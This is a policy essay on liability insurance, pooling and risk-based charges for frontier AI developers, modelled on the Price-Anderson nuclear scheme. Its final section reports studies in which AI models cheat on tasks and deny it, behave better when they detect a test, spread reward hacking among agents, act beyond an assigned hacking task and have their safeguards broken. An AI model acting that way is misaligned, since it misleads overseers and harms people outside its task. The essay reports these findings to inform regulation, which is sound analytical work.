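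In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, starts from the care a firm would take without insurance. That is often too little, because a firm may lack the assets to pay for a disaster or may expect the government to step in. Insurance makes the firm less careful still, especially when the policy is large. The insurer can counter this by charging according to risk, inspecting, setting conditions, refusing cover, making the customer bear part of each loss, paying for safety research or lobbying for stricter rules. In this framework, insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the loss of caution.

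Trout expects insurers to do the most good with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since customers already punish firms whose products harm them. Trout examines how insurers price catastrophes from nuclear power, cyber attacks, pandemics and terrorism. Trout's preferred arrangement, a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, resembles the one used for nuclear power.

In the primary layer, ANI adjusts the price for risk, inspects plants, and can suspend cover if an operator refuses to correct a danger. At Fermi 2, the policy would pay less than 1 per cent of the worst estimated loss, so it does little to make an operator careless about such an accident, but it also gives ANI little reason to study one. In the secondary layer, licensees carry about thirty times as much risk for one another, but the master policy provides neither risk-based prices nor inspections. They depend on INPO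 and the NRC to learn about one another's risks and to discipline unsafe operators.

### Whether licensing makes the price unimportant

Defenders of the Act can reply that the price hardly matters because the NRC decides how safe a reactor must be. An economist writing for Econlib (2005) thought an agency could probably balance the costs and benefits of safety better than lawsuits could. Another economist, Lynne Kiesling, doubted that a central authority under political and economic pressure could assess those costs and benefits well.

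The NRC's rules take into account losses that the charges leave out. The licence-renewal studies count the whole off-site cost of an accident, including the part that no insurer or licensee would pay. A safety improvement can therefore look worthwhile in such a study even if it would not reduce the operator's liability. But the rule only requires the applicant to consider the costs and benefits, and the applicant does the calculation.

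Safety rules also leave operators some choice. In the 1990s, the City of Toronto and others challenged Canada's liability cap in court, and the economist Ralph Winter testified for them. He cited an internal Ontario Hydro memo as evidence that the utility had discretion over safety even under regulation and looked for alternatives to spending more. Winter concluded that the cap made accidents more likely but said nobody could calculate by how much. Heyes took the same position on the American cap and said he tended to be sceptical of regulators.

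The NRC's inspection results might be of little use for setting premiums. In 2019 its inspectors recorded 422 findings at American plants and rated more than 99 per cent of them as having very low safety or security significance. A surcharge based on serious findings would therefore have applied to very few plants.

The argument from licensing depends on the NRC continuing to inspect plants. The law firm Morgan Lewis's blog *Up & Atom* (2026) reports that NRC revisions reflect a cut of about 38 per cent in resources for safety inspections. If a plant's condition worsened as a result, ANI's premium is the only one of the four charges that could rise, and ANI's underwriters learn about a plant's regulatory performance partly from the NRC.

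## How catastrophic losses could be shared among a few AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of them say their technology could cause a catastrophe. In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a US company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

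A liability scheme can deal only with disasters that leave behind claimants, courts and companies able to pay, so it could not compensate for extinction. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Price-Anderson goes further by requiring reactor owners to prove in advance that they could pay.

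### What liability cover developers can buy

Most developers rely on ordinary business policies. In an article from 2025, Trout listed the three most relevant kinds:

| Policy | Claims it might cover |
|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions | An AI agent gives wrong information, writes faulty code or makes a financial transaction in breach of contract |
| Commercial general liability | An AI agent built into a physical product injures someone or damages property |
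| Cyber | An AI agent creates a security hole or worsens a data breach, under some policies only |

Very few of these policies mentioned AI, so insurers could argue that they had never agreed to cover it. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when a contract is ambiguous, and brokers expected the policies to pay for most of the small AI losses seen up to then.

Insurers have since been closing that gap. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies. The insurer WR Berkley proposed one that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI is a minor part of a product, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. Mosaic, which sells specialist cover for software with AI features, declined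 to insure large language models because it found their outputs too unpredictable. These exclusions may be hard to apply because, as EconoFact points out, an insurer cannot always prove that AI was involved in a loss.

The gap in insurance coverage for catastrophes is older. Trout thought it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one error, however many people sue over it.

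Few AI developers' insurance limits are public. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though people familiar with the policy disagreed about the figure. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not pay the whole sum, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

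### Why a "maximum available" rule would ask for little

Congress required operators of large reactors to carry the most private insurance available at reasonable cost. If the $300 million figure is right and still holds, the same rule would require OpenAI to carry three fifths of a reactor's primary cover, or 2 per cent of the roughly $15 billion in the nuclear secondary layer. Because the requirement depends on what insurers offer, it would fall if they withdrew.

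The rule also sets the amount of coverage but not which accidents the policy must cover. A developer could comply by buying the largest policy on the market even if that policy excluded power grid failures.

Neither problem arose for reactors, because insurers had already formed pools to sell nuclear cover when they excluded nuclear risk from their ordinary policies. Insurers are now writing similar exclusions for AI, but the specialists starting to offer AI cover are small and mostly serve businesses that use AI. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that one of them, Harbor, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents and insure the remaining risk.

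A pool for developers could offer much more than $300 million. Trout put the upper limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion, because the largest single policies are worth low billions and a few companies hold several. That estimate looks optimistic for an untested risk. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus. If they all risked 0.1 per cent of it on one developer, the same share that ANI's members risk on one nuclear site, the developer could buy about $1.1 billion of cover.

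Congress could instead set a minimum amount and list the hazards a policy must cover, then let developers make up any shortfall with other proof of funds. One such proof could be a company's own fund. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, but money that a company controls can be lost if the company fails. For similar reasons, Trout would bar "pure captives", insurers that a company owns and that cover only that company.

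### Six developers in place of 95 reactors

The secondary layer depends on having many members. Each of the 95 reactors pledges about $158 million, for a total of $15 billion. The table shows what each paying member would have to contribute if Congress wanted the same sum from six AI developers.

| Members unable to pay | Each remaining reactor | Each remaining developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $158 million | $2.5 billion |
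| One | $160 million | $3 billion |
| Two | $161 million | $3.75 billion |
| Three | $163 million | $5 billion |

Under Price-Anderson, the NRC, not the other members, covers a defaulter's share until it recovers the debt. Taxpayers would have to advance about 1 per cent of the fund after one default among 95 reactors, but 17 per cent after one default among six developers. For the other five developers to raise $15 billion without the Treasury when the developer at fault has failed, Congress would have to set the cap on each developer's share at $3 billion from the start.

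That default is also more likely than in the nuclear case. A utility with a ruined reactor can usually keep selling electricity from its other plants. An AI developer whose main model caused a disaster might have to withdraw it, and would then lose much of its income just as payment came due.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily afford the pledge. Each has net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, by Trout's account. It is less clear whether Anthropic could afford it. The company reported $16.3 billion of revenue and an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A pledge of $2.5 billion would be 15 per cent of that revenue. Anthropic would fail the NRC's earnings tests by a wide margin, but those tests can mislead, as they did for PG&E, and a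 loss five times as large as revenue probably includes non-cash accounting charges.

Spreading the payments over several years would help AI developers less than it helps utilities. On the nuclear timetable, each developer would pay about $390 million a year for six years and the rest in the seventh. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is less than seven years old.

A small pool has the advantage of giving each member more reason to prevent accidents. If the owner of a single reactor carelessly causes a loss that reaches the secondary layer, it pays about 1 per cent of that layer's share, whereas one of six AI developers would pay a sixth. The other five would also pay a sixth each, and the six could monitor one another more easily than the owners of 95 reactors can.

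Retrospective premiums would not solve the winner's curse, another problem Trout raises. The developers that come to lead the industry may be those that most underestimate its dangers. Insurance corrects for this by replacing an uncertain future cost with a certain present one. A premium due only after a disaster leaves the cost uncertain and in the future, so an overconfident company would treat it as free.

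### When one flaw hits several developers

Pooling works best when members have accidents independently, which may not be true of AI developers. They use similar training methods and rent computing from some of the same cloud companies, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes how an error in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it, and how harmful outputs can pass into the training data of other systems. The first example concerns one developer with many customers, so extending it to several developers failing together is an inference, though a natural one.

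The effect on a pool can be calculated. Assume that every member has the same yearly chance of causing the same loss. Pooling leaves each member's average cost unchanged, but it reduces how much that cost varies from year to year. Measured by the standard deviation, the variation left after pooling, compared with a member standing alone, is

√((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

where n is the number of members and r is the correlation between their accidents, from 0 for independent accidents to 1 for accidents that always happen together.

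| Correlation | Variation left with 95 members | Variation left with 6 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 0.1 | 33 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.3 | 55 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 0.5 | 71 per cent | 76 per cent |

Nobody knows the correlation for AI developers. If it is as high as 0.3, even 95 of them would make a poor pool, so adding more members would not solve the problem.

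The law would also have to say whether damage from a shared flaw counts as one incident or several. Suppose the same flaw leads three of the six developers' models to cause $15 billion of damage each.

| How the law counts it | Money for $45 billion of damage | Each developer's share if all six pay | Each share if only the other three can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | $15 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
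| Three incidents | $45 billion | $7.5 billion | $15 billion |

If the losses count as one incident, the pool is protected but victims recover only a third of their losses. Treating them as three incidents would compensate victims in full only if each developer could pay $7.5 billion, while the government might be ordering all of them to switch off similar models. No court has settled the same question for reactors.

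### Whether the government should carry most of the risk at first

In 1957 the Treasury stood behind 89 per cent of the money available for a reactor accident. Congress could treat AI the same way and set

federal share = $15 billion − private insurance − (number of developers × pledge)

With $300 million of insurance and six pledges of $1 billion each, the government would carry $8.7 billion, or 58 per cent.

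The strongest argument for a federal layer of cover is timing. Nuclear power and AI both began with few companies, almost no loss records and cautious insurers, and a federal layer would protect victims while private cover grew. The federal layer for nuclear power also cost little, because no accident at a commercial reactor used up the insurance beneath it. The government may have to pay after an AI disaster anyway, since it could hardly refuse to help, and an explicit promise would at least let it charge for the risk beforehand.

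The nuclear indemnity ended in 1982 only because utilities had kept adding reactors to the pool. At a pledge of $1 billion each, it would take 15 frontier developers to end the AI indemnity, and the number of developers may shrink instead. In a 2024 paper, Trout cites scholars who expect the industry to produce natural monopolies. The Treasury could then stop indemnifying developers only if insurers offered much more coverage or Congress raised the pledge to about $2.45 billion, which developers would resist. Raising the pledge on a fixed timetable would be safer than waiting for more developers to join the pool.

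The original reason for the Price-Anderson Act also does not apply to AI. In 1957, companies would not build reactors without a limit on liability, but AI developers are already building without one, and OpenAI alone had raised about $60 billion from investors by October 2025. An indemnity would therefore protect victims but would not be needed to create the industry.

Insurers' caution may still hold back businesses from adopting AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) makes this argument and proposes government measures to build an insurance market. This concern is a reason to help businesses that use AI get ordinary coverage, but it does not by itself justify using public money to cover large developers' catastrophic losses.

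Tran objects that commercial firms drive most AI development and that, unlike vaccines, its outputs are not clearly a public good. State-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits, and governments competing for developers might weaken their rules. Tran makes an exception where the government is closely involved in the activity or benefits directly from it.

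In 1957, the government indemnified only reactors that it had licensed and could shut down. It has no similar powers over AI developers today, and indemnifying them without such powers would expose taxpayers to risks that no official had examined.

### What the law would have to define first

A nuclear incident always involves nuclear material, but harm from AI has no comparable physical feature that identifies it. Trout's 2024 paper proposes the category "Critical AI Occurrence" for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define the category by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what was harmed (such as critical infrastructure).

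A damage threshold is the simplest of these. A bill drafted by Anthropic defines a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, according to Kyrylenko's *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026). Inflation has reduced the real value of the NRC's dollar tests for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so an AI threshold should rise with prices. A sharp threshold also treats victims of similar accidents differently. If the fund paid only above $1 billion, the victims of a $900 million accident would have to prove negligence in ordinary courts, while those of a slightly larger one would not.

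A near miss produces few claims but may lead to large precautionary costs, as the Three Mile Island accident did when people nearby evacuated. If officials told hospitals and banks to disconnect a faulty AI model, lawmakers would have to decide whether the fund should pay for the disruption. Price-Anderson covers evacuation costs if an authorised official gave a reasonable order to evacuate, and a similar condition would suit AI.

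Causation would probably cause the most litigation. The Three Mile Island injury suits failed on this point even though experts can measure radiation, and AI leaves no similar dose to measure. If a criminal uses a chatbot for part of a cyberattack, a court must decide how much of the damage would have happened without it, and the developer holds most of the records. Trout recommends removing the need to prove fault, but plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. Tran describes European reforms and proposals that shift part of the burden of proof to companies, for example by presuming that an AI system was defective unless the company shows otherwise. Developers would also have to keep usage logs, because a presumption is fair only if they can rebut it.

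Under Price-Anderson, victims may sue anyone responsible, and the same fund pays the claims no matter whom they sue. Trout wants victims of a Critical AI Occurrence to be able to sue only the developer. Trout reasons that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than users can, especially as models act more independently, and that insurers could commit more money if one accident could not trigger many companies' policies.

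Exclusive liability works poorly when someone other than the developer changes the model. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a customer can remove the safeguards. If only the developer were liable, that customer would have no financial reason to be careful. The American version of channelling avoids some of this problem because deployers remain liable, and if Congress allowed it, the fund could recover money from a deployer that acted deliberately.

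Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and conclude that AI companies should be liable for misuse of their systems. That seems right when a model is stolen, but to apply the rule to misuse by paying customers, lawmakers would have to specify which safeguards are adequate.

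**The ceiling** needs the most caution. Trout favours a ceiling well above what the liable companies could pay, but suggests that one much above $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful. Six developers sharing $200 billion equally would each owe about $33 billion, or $40 billion if one could not pay. Trout estimates that insurers could contribute at most a tenth of the $200 billion.

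A $15 billion ceiling would be affordable but could leave victims worse off than they are now. Most reactor owners could not pay the full nuclear limit on their own, so the limit denies claimants little money they could otherwise have collected. The same limit would shield hundreds of billions of dollars of Alphabet's or Microsoft's assets from people the company had harmed. Kierans and colleagues add that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

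### Proposals and bills

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a scheme closest to the nuclear model, with capped and exclusive liability, compulsory insurance, and government cover for losses that private insurers cannot bear. The 2025 article would require insurance only for catastrophic risks, to push a few large developers into the kind of specialised mutual insurer that Trout prefers.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) develops that idea. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. These reviews would be harder for AI developers than for utilities because developers compete for the same customers, which utilities rarely do, and because their incident reports could reveal how their models work. The proposal also focuses more on preventing losses than on paying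 for them, and a mutual of six developers would be as exposed to shared causes of loss as any other pool of six.

Kierans and colleagues emphasize a fund less. They want developers to document how they manage risk, and they suggest that a federal body certify this work and that certified developers have their liability capped in return. They cite Price-Anderson as evidence that a cap can encourage companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. The analogy is loose because reactor owners had to meet the safety rules to get a licence, whether or not the law capped their liability.

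Lawmakers have focused on who can sue and which models companies may release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue developers, and a framework for catastrophic AI risks from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to start disputes over who pays.

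The published summaries of these plans mention no requirement to carry insurance. If Congress made it easier to win a case without also requiring developers to prove they could pay, victims of a large developer would probably gain, since the developer could pay many judgments from its own assets, but victims of a smaller one might win a judgment against a company that was already bankrupt.

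## How a frontier AI regulator could set risk-based charges

The NRC can leave most of the pricing of nuclear liability cover to others because nuclear regulation has stronger tools for keeping operators careful. In December 2026, a regulator of frontier AI developers would have few of these tools.

### What the NRC can rely on

The NRC licenses and inspects every reactor and can close one, so an operator that ignores a danger risks a shutdown as well as a higher premium. No American agency licenses AI models. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

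A reactor's danger also changes slowly. Its licence fixes its maximum power, and its design and surroundings stay much the same, so last year's premium is still roughly right. AI models change much faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, uses a simulated corporate network as its hardest test of hacking skill. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the test in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A regulator that based its charge on the older model's results would have treated this danger as negligible.

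ANI has rated reactor sites since the 1950s. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that ANI's engineering rating factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' safety index. ANI's staff read both bodies' reviews, so the correlation is weaker evidence of ANI's skill than it seems. Still, three organisations have assessed each plant, whereas insurers who cover AI are new to the work and have no inspectorate's findings to draw on.

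### Four ways to set a charge

| Method | Inputs | Staff | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | Computing power used in training, number of users | A few analysts | Careful and careless developers pay the same, and the figures go out of date |
| Rating by private insurers | Inspections, company records, the insurers' own models | Insurers' engineers and underwriters, plus officials who check the insurers' finances | Insurers refuse cover, overlook new hazards or help customers avoid blame |
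| Regulator's own assessment | Direct access to models, incident files and security systems | Many technical specialists and a secure laboratory | Developers know more than the examiners, and testing falls behind new releases |
| Survey of experts | Estimates from developers, insurers, officials and independent researchers | A small survey office, plus economists who estimate damage | Experts share a blind spot, or developers answer strategically |

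### A formula with a hazard factor

The regulator could set charges with a fixed formula modeled on the NRC's rule for small reactors, which multiplies a base amount that depends on the reactor's power by a factor for the nearby population. For AI, the formula could use the computing power that went into a model and the number of people who use it. Developers could report both figures and auditors could check them.

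Such a formula would do little to encourage safety. Trout expects the worst results from national compensation funds such as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, whose main income is a fixed tax per barrel. These funds pay victims but give companies no reason to be careful, so they make sense only alongside strict regulation. Price-Anderson combines flat charges with strict regulation, which an AI regulator's flat charges would lack.

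A developer could also avoid a size threshold by training a model just below it, much as a company could stay out of the nuclear secondary layer by building several 90 MWe reactors.

A hazard factor could make careless developers pay more:

yearly charge = base sum for exposure × hazard factor

All the figures in this example are invented. The regulator sets the base sum at $5 million for every 100 million users. A typical developer has a hazard factor of 1, and the factor can range from 0.5 to 2. Two developers, Alder and Birch, each have 300 million users. Alder is unusually safe and Birch is unusually dangerous, but Birch's models do well on the regulator's tests.

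| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Base sum | $15 million | $15 million |
| Correct hazard factor | 0.5 | 2 |
| Correct charge | $7.5 million | $30 million |
| Factor the regulator assigns | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual charge | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |

Birch pays $22.5 million a year too little. If it could halve its true risk by spending $10 million a year, an accurate factor would fall from 2 to 1 and save it $15 million a year, more than the safety work cost. But Birch would save nothing, because its factor is already at the minimum.

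A test that developers can learn to pass would be worse, because the charge would reward spending on test scores instead of safety. If Birch had a factor of 2 but could spend $3 million training its models to score better, it could save the same $15 million without becoming any safer.

The mistake would cost other companies far more if the regulator used the same factors to divide the bill after a disaster. Suppose six developers of equal size share a $15 billion loss, and their correct factors are 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. Birch should pay

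$15 billion × 2 ÷ 6.5 = $4.6 billion

If the regulator rates Birch at 0.5, its share falls to $1.5 billion. Each of the four typical developers then pays $3 billion instead of $2.3 billion.

### Rating by private insurers

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to get the factor right. But Trout expects a poorly designed insurance requirement to achieve little. If lawmakers made many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait to learn from claims what to charge. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

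Trout recommends a requirement with these features:

- It applies only to the few developers at the frontier.
- Each carries about $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophic risks.
- The policy may not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.
- The insurer has a strong financial rating and is not a subsidiary that covers only its parent.
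- Insurers might also have to search systematically for new threats.

Ordinary insurers probably would not sell such a policy. Based on conversations with people in the industry, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit per year, and the market to fail much above $500 million. ANI charges about 0.22 per cent. A price of 6 to 10 per cent would pay for a loss of the full limit every 10 to 17 years, so it must include a large allowance for uncertainty about the risk.

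Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they do not, threaten to make insurers cover them jointly. A mutual could return surplus premiums to its members and borrow engineers from them. Either arrangement would probably create the single specialised insurer that Trout prefers.

Insurers have a mixed record on catastrophes. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers who covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have recognised but fail on those they have not thought of. AI may pose many dangers that insurers have not thought of.

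Trout also cites a 1981 study that used premiums to calculate how often nuclear insurers expected serious core damage, and the result was once in 400 reactor-years. The main government study had estimated once in 20,000, and a 1992 review found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the accident record. This comparison probably gives the insurers too much credit, because much of the premium has little to do with severe accidents.

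Rating individual developers would be harder than pricing the whole market. Cyber insurers collected enough in 2017 to absorb two large attacks, with claims at 32.4 per cent of premiums that year, but that does not show they could tell safer customers from riskier ones. The critics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think AI insurers would have to rely on crude measures such as a company's size and the sectors it serves. Trout accepts much of this, but argues that crude prices could still discourage developers from releasing products too quickly or too widely. Such prices would do less to make a developer more careful about each product.

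An insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff found that some cyber insurers hire lawyers who help customers conceal damaging information. If a rule made AI developers liable without proof of fault, they would gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

### Assessment by the regulator

A public regulator would not have to earn a profit, and it could demand evidence that companies would not show an insurer. It could also use classified information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests of models, such as tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack computer systems. These scores would give insurers evidence that no private tester could produce.

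The regulator would need staff who could test each major model before release, and a safe place to do it. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside their assigned task. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the regulator relied on such tests, it would need a rule for setting charges while they were paused. Keeping the old factor would favour any developer whose newest model was more dangerous than its last.

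Politics could also keep the charge too low. Congress has not changed the nuclear indemnity fee of $30 per MWt since 1957, and AI developers would have far more reason to lobby over their charges than the owners of small reactors do.

### Surveys of experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a survey because a government agency would struggle to learn as much as the companies know. Every developer that trained a model above a set size would have to join a federal indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor that accounts for better algorithms.

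An agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and would survey developers, insurers, officials and independent experts on how likely each disaster was. It would repeat the survey about once a year and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys. Only developers that had taken part in the latest survey could train a large new model.

Nobody can check most of these answers, because the disasters may never happen. Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts how many others will choose each option. The method then pays more for answers that prove more common than people predicted:

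information score = ln(actual share choosing an answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows an invented survey on the yearly chance of a disaster.

| Answer | Average predicted share | Actual share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 per cent | 55 per cent | 40 per cent | −0.32 |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 30 per cent | 35 per cent | +0.15 |
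| Above 1 per cent | 15 per cent | 25 per cent | +0.51 |

The smallest group earns the most because its answer was the most common relative to what respondents predicted. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so a person who thinks the risk is high expects more high answers than other respondents predict. Answering honestly therefore looks like the best way to score well. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the group's answers, which gives respondents a reason to predict carefully.

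Honesty is the best strategy only for someone who expects most others to be honest, so Trout proposes that independent experts greatly outnumber developers among the respondents. The method also assumes that respondents start from similar beliefs and differ because they have seen different evidence, but AI researchers often disagree about more basic matters.

Developers would also have a reason to lie. Suppose 100 people respond, the agency uses their average estimate, and the disaster would cost $15 billion. A developer that lowered its answer from 1 per cent to zero would cut the average by 0.01 percentage points and its fee by $1.5 million. Trout suggests making the scoring rewards much larger or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee.

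If the agency ignores a developer's own answer when setting its fee, the developer could raise that answer from 1 per cent to 10 per cent and add $13.5 million to each rival's fee at no cost to itself. Trout welcomes this rivalry as a barrier to collusion, but it rewards exaggeration. Trout would also pay whistleblowers and fine developers that collude, and the agency would need both measures, since a handful of companies can easily coordinate their answers.

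After the survey, the agency would still have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose 75 experts put the chance of the $15 billion disaster at 0.01 per cent and 25 put it at 1 per cent. The fee would be $1.5 million if the agency used the median answer and $38.6 million if it used the average. Even if every expert answered honestly, the fee would depend mostly on which of these the agency chose.

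Trout criticises the nuclear indemnity fee because it could influence only the choice of reactor size. The same objection applies to a fee that depends only on effective compute. Two developers that trained equally large models would pay the same, even if one had much better safeguards. The agency could avoid this by asking independent experts about each developer separately, but few would know enough to answer.

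The programme would return some of the money through safety research. Under a matching formula called quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If six developers each gave $1 million, the project would get $36 million, of which $30 million would be public money, but if one developer gave the whole $6 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that several companies find useful, and that research could lower everyone's fees if the experts noticed the improvement in safety.

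Trout acknowledges that both mechanisms need more testing. Studies of the scoring method so far fit the theory, but an agency could not assume that it works as well when respondents have millions of dollars at stake. Even honest experts can share the same mistake.

### What the hazard factor could rest on

Whichever method the regulator chose, someone would have to judge how dangerous each developer's models were. Independent test results now exist for many of them. The security company Gray Swan runs 17 sets of tests and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes these results for three models released in November 2026:

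| Model | Chemical weapons safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological weapons safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the model cheated on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 per cent | 2.9 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 per cent | 3.3 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 per cent | 6.2 per cent | 8.0 per cent |

All three tests rank the models in the same order, which is encouraging, but the size of the gap varies. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is four times GPT-6.2 Astra's on chemical safeguards, about twice as high on biological safeguards and ten times as high on cheating. None of these ratios measures how much more likely a catastrophe is. Models from the same developer can also differ. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs, so a single factor for all of Google's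 models would hide a large difference.

Small failure rates can also be misleading. In a Gray Swan competition in November, the strongest model's safeguards failed in 0.3 per cent of attempts and the weakest model's in 11.4 per cent. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 95 per cent chance of getting past the strongest model's safeguards at least once. The gap between the two models would therefore matter much more against casual misuse than against a determined attacker.

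Cheating can distort the test scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on security tasks. They passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating (for example, finding published solutions online). If the hazard factor rose in proportion to the pass rate, cheating would make the average charge 59 per cent too high and some charges up to five times too high. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute also found cheating in all five models it examined, and that most would not admit it when asked.

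Other errors would make charges too low. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it will in ordinary use. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. Models may also behave worse in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, which a regulator would miss if it tested models one at a time.

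Security against theft may be the easiest input to use, because an inspector can check whether a company has particular controls. Cyber insurers already refuse to cover some customers that do not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests similar conditions for AI developers, such as protection against hidden instructions that hijack a model. An insurer can set these conditions without calculating how much safer each control makes the company.

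Incident records are still too poor to base charges on. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, and an AI classifier rated 3.4 per cent of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they do not show how often people used each model without trouble, so popular models would look more dangerous because more people use them. If charges rose with reported incidents, developers would also have a reason to report fewer. The regulator could instead charge more for concealed incidents than for disclosed ones.

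A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers write their own, and their methods are even less settled than those behind the inconsistent nuclear plant studies of the 1990s. A safety case can help an expert find weak assumptions, but it would be a poor basis for calculating a precise factor in the charge. The regulator might do best to treat it as a condition, and reduce the charge only after a reviewer accepts it.

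Outside audits could provide more consistent evidence. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the listed commitments don't require the companies to share the findings with an insurer. Each company will hire its own auditor, who may not want to lose a client. A regulator could instead choose the auditors itself and bill the developers.

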